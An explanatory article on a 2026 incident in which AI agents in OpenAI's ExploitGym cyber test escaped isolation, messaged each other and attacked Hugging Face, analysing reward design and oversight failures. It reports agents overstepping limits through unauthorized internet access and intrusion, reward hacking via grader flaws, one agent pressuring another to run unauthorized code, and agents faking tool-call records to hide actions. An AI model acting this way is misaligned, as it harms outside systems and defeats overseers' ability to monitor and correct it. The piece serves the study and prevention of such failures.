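In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they found a way to leave messages for each other, got onto the internet and attacked outside systems that might hold something useful for their tasks. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

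Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. Ozer and colleagues cite the groups' finding that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 took part in the intrusion.

#### What the training rewarded

The technical report traces the behavior back to training runs in May. In one case, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. The agent spent a long time looking for a solution, then tried to get around the restrictions on its internet access. A few days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note asking other agents for it, and more agents soon began trading messages through the same service.

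The clearest evidence about reward comes from an agent that had to recreate a software package. It exploited a flaw in the testing system to access the original, copied it and received a high reward. Its written reasoning included a brief question about whether this was allowed. Either the reward didn't count the copying as a violation, or the penalty was too small to lower the reward much.

OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model. As training went on, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code and tested the limits of their tools. The training reinforced this behavior, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to what the model did in July.

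#### Trying to satisfy a scorer

OpenAI describes looking up answers online as a main cause of the incident. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The two explanations overlap. According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. But they had read ExploitGym's published code, which also checks whether an agent found the flag in the intended way, and they expected to fail that check. Some kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the flag.

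OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the second check, so the agents gained nothing from this effort. Their behavior complicates the usual advice to make the success test stricter. Checking for the intended solution is a sensible way to stop an agent from getting credit for a stolen flag, but these agents committed further violations because they believed such a check existed and still couldn't solve the task honestly.

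Many of the tasks may have had no honest solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way to give up as another main cause.

The four-term reward suggests two ways to give an agent a reason to give up. The first is to penalize each tool call. Suppose an agent thinks that 200 more calls would give it a 1% chance of success. Without a penalty, continuing is worth 0.01 and giving up is worth 0, so the agent continues. With a penalty of κ = 0.0001 per call, continuing is worth 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, so it stops. The second is to give a small reward for honestly reporting failure. If that reward were 0.05, the agent would give up once it thought its chance of success was below 5%. A larger reward would risk the inaction trap, since the agent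 would also give up on tasks it could have solved with more effort. OpenAI hasn't shown that either change would have prevented the intrusion, and agents that expected their attacks to work might have continued anyway.

#### Warnings that led to no override

An override penalty wouldn't have helped much, because people noticed some of the behavior and let it continue. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents doing the same thing in an ExploitGym test. According to the technical report, the staff on call advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. H would have stayed at zero, as it does when a supervisor sees a doubtful refund and doesn't cancel it.

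Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs. Ozer and colleagues, again citing the independent investigation, write that when agents tried to hide their actions, they succeeded in faking their own tool-call records about 7% of the time. A rule checker that relied on those records would have missed some of their violations.

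### Evidence and inference about the incident

OpenAI's account shows that training sometimes rewarded agents for breaking into things and that agents in the July test reasoned about how to satisfy a scorer, but not that the first caused the second. To test that, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without rewarding that behavior and then give it the same impossible tasks. The model might also have attacked other systems because it was very persistent, or because other agents encouraged it. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

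Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13. That period covers the intrusion but not the training in May and June, so their independent investigation can't confirm that training reinforced the probing. That claim rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

The written reasoning OpenAI published shows that the question of permission came up for at least some agents. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then continued because it might still reach its goal. Written reasoning isn't a perfect guide to why a model acts, but for these agents it contradicts an earlier suggestion by Fortune (2026). In July, before OpenAI released its findings, Fortune wrote that the models may not even have considered what they were doing to be cheating.

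Ozer and colleagues simulated how reward hacking could lead to an incident like this one. One input, "reward pressure", has a weak correlation of 0.02 with simulated incidents, compared with 0.09 for the agent's ability. Both correlations depend on the ranges and formulas the researchers chose. They acknowledge that the simulation doesn't measure how much reward pressure contributed to the real incident.

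CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A better reward function would therefore not have been a complete solution. Proper isolation would have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face regardless of their training, just as a payment tool can be set not to run before the identity check.

### What developers changed

OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. According to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28. After its own models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic reported halting external hacking tests and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026).

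Although a pause doesn't change which behavior a reward function rewards, it gives a developer time to remove impossible tasks and fix graders that reward cheating. OpenAI says it has invested heavily in this work. It is also using more computing power for monitors that read a model's written reasoning, so that staff can step in sooner.

OpenAI keeps models' written reasoning away from the automated graders that set the reward, to avoid training models to obscure it. In the incident, OpenAI found the rise in probing during training by reviewing the agents' reasoning, which would have been much harder if training had taught them to leave out the incriminating parts.

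In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed to reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorized to do in internal tests. In effect, OpenAI treated staying within scope as a constraint on release, regardless of the model's abilities. But this constraint applies only after training, so it can keep an agent like this from the public without making the next one any less likely to overstep.
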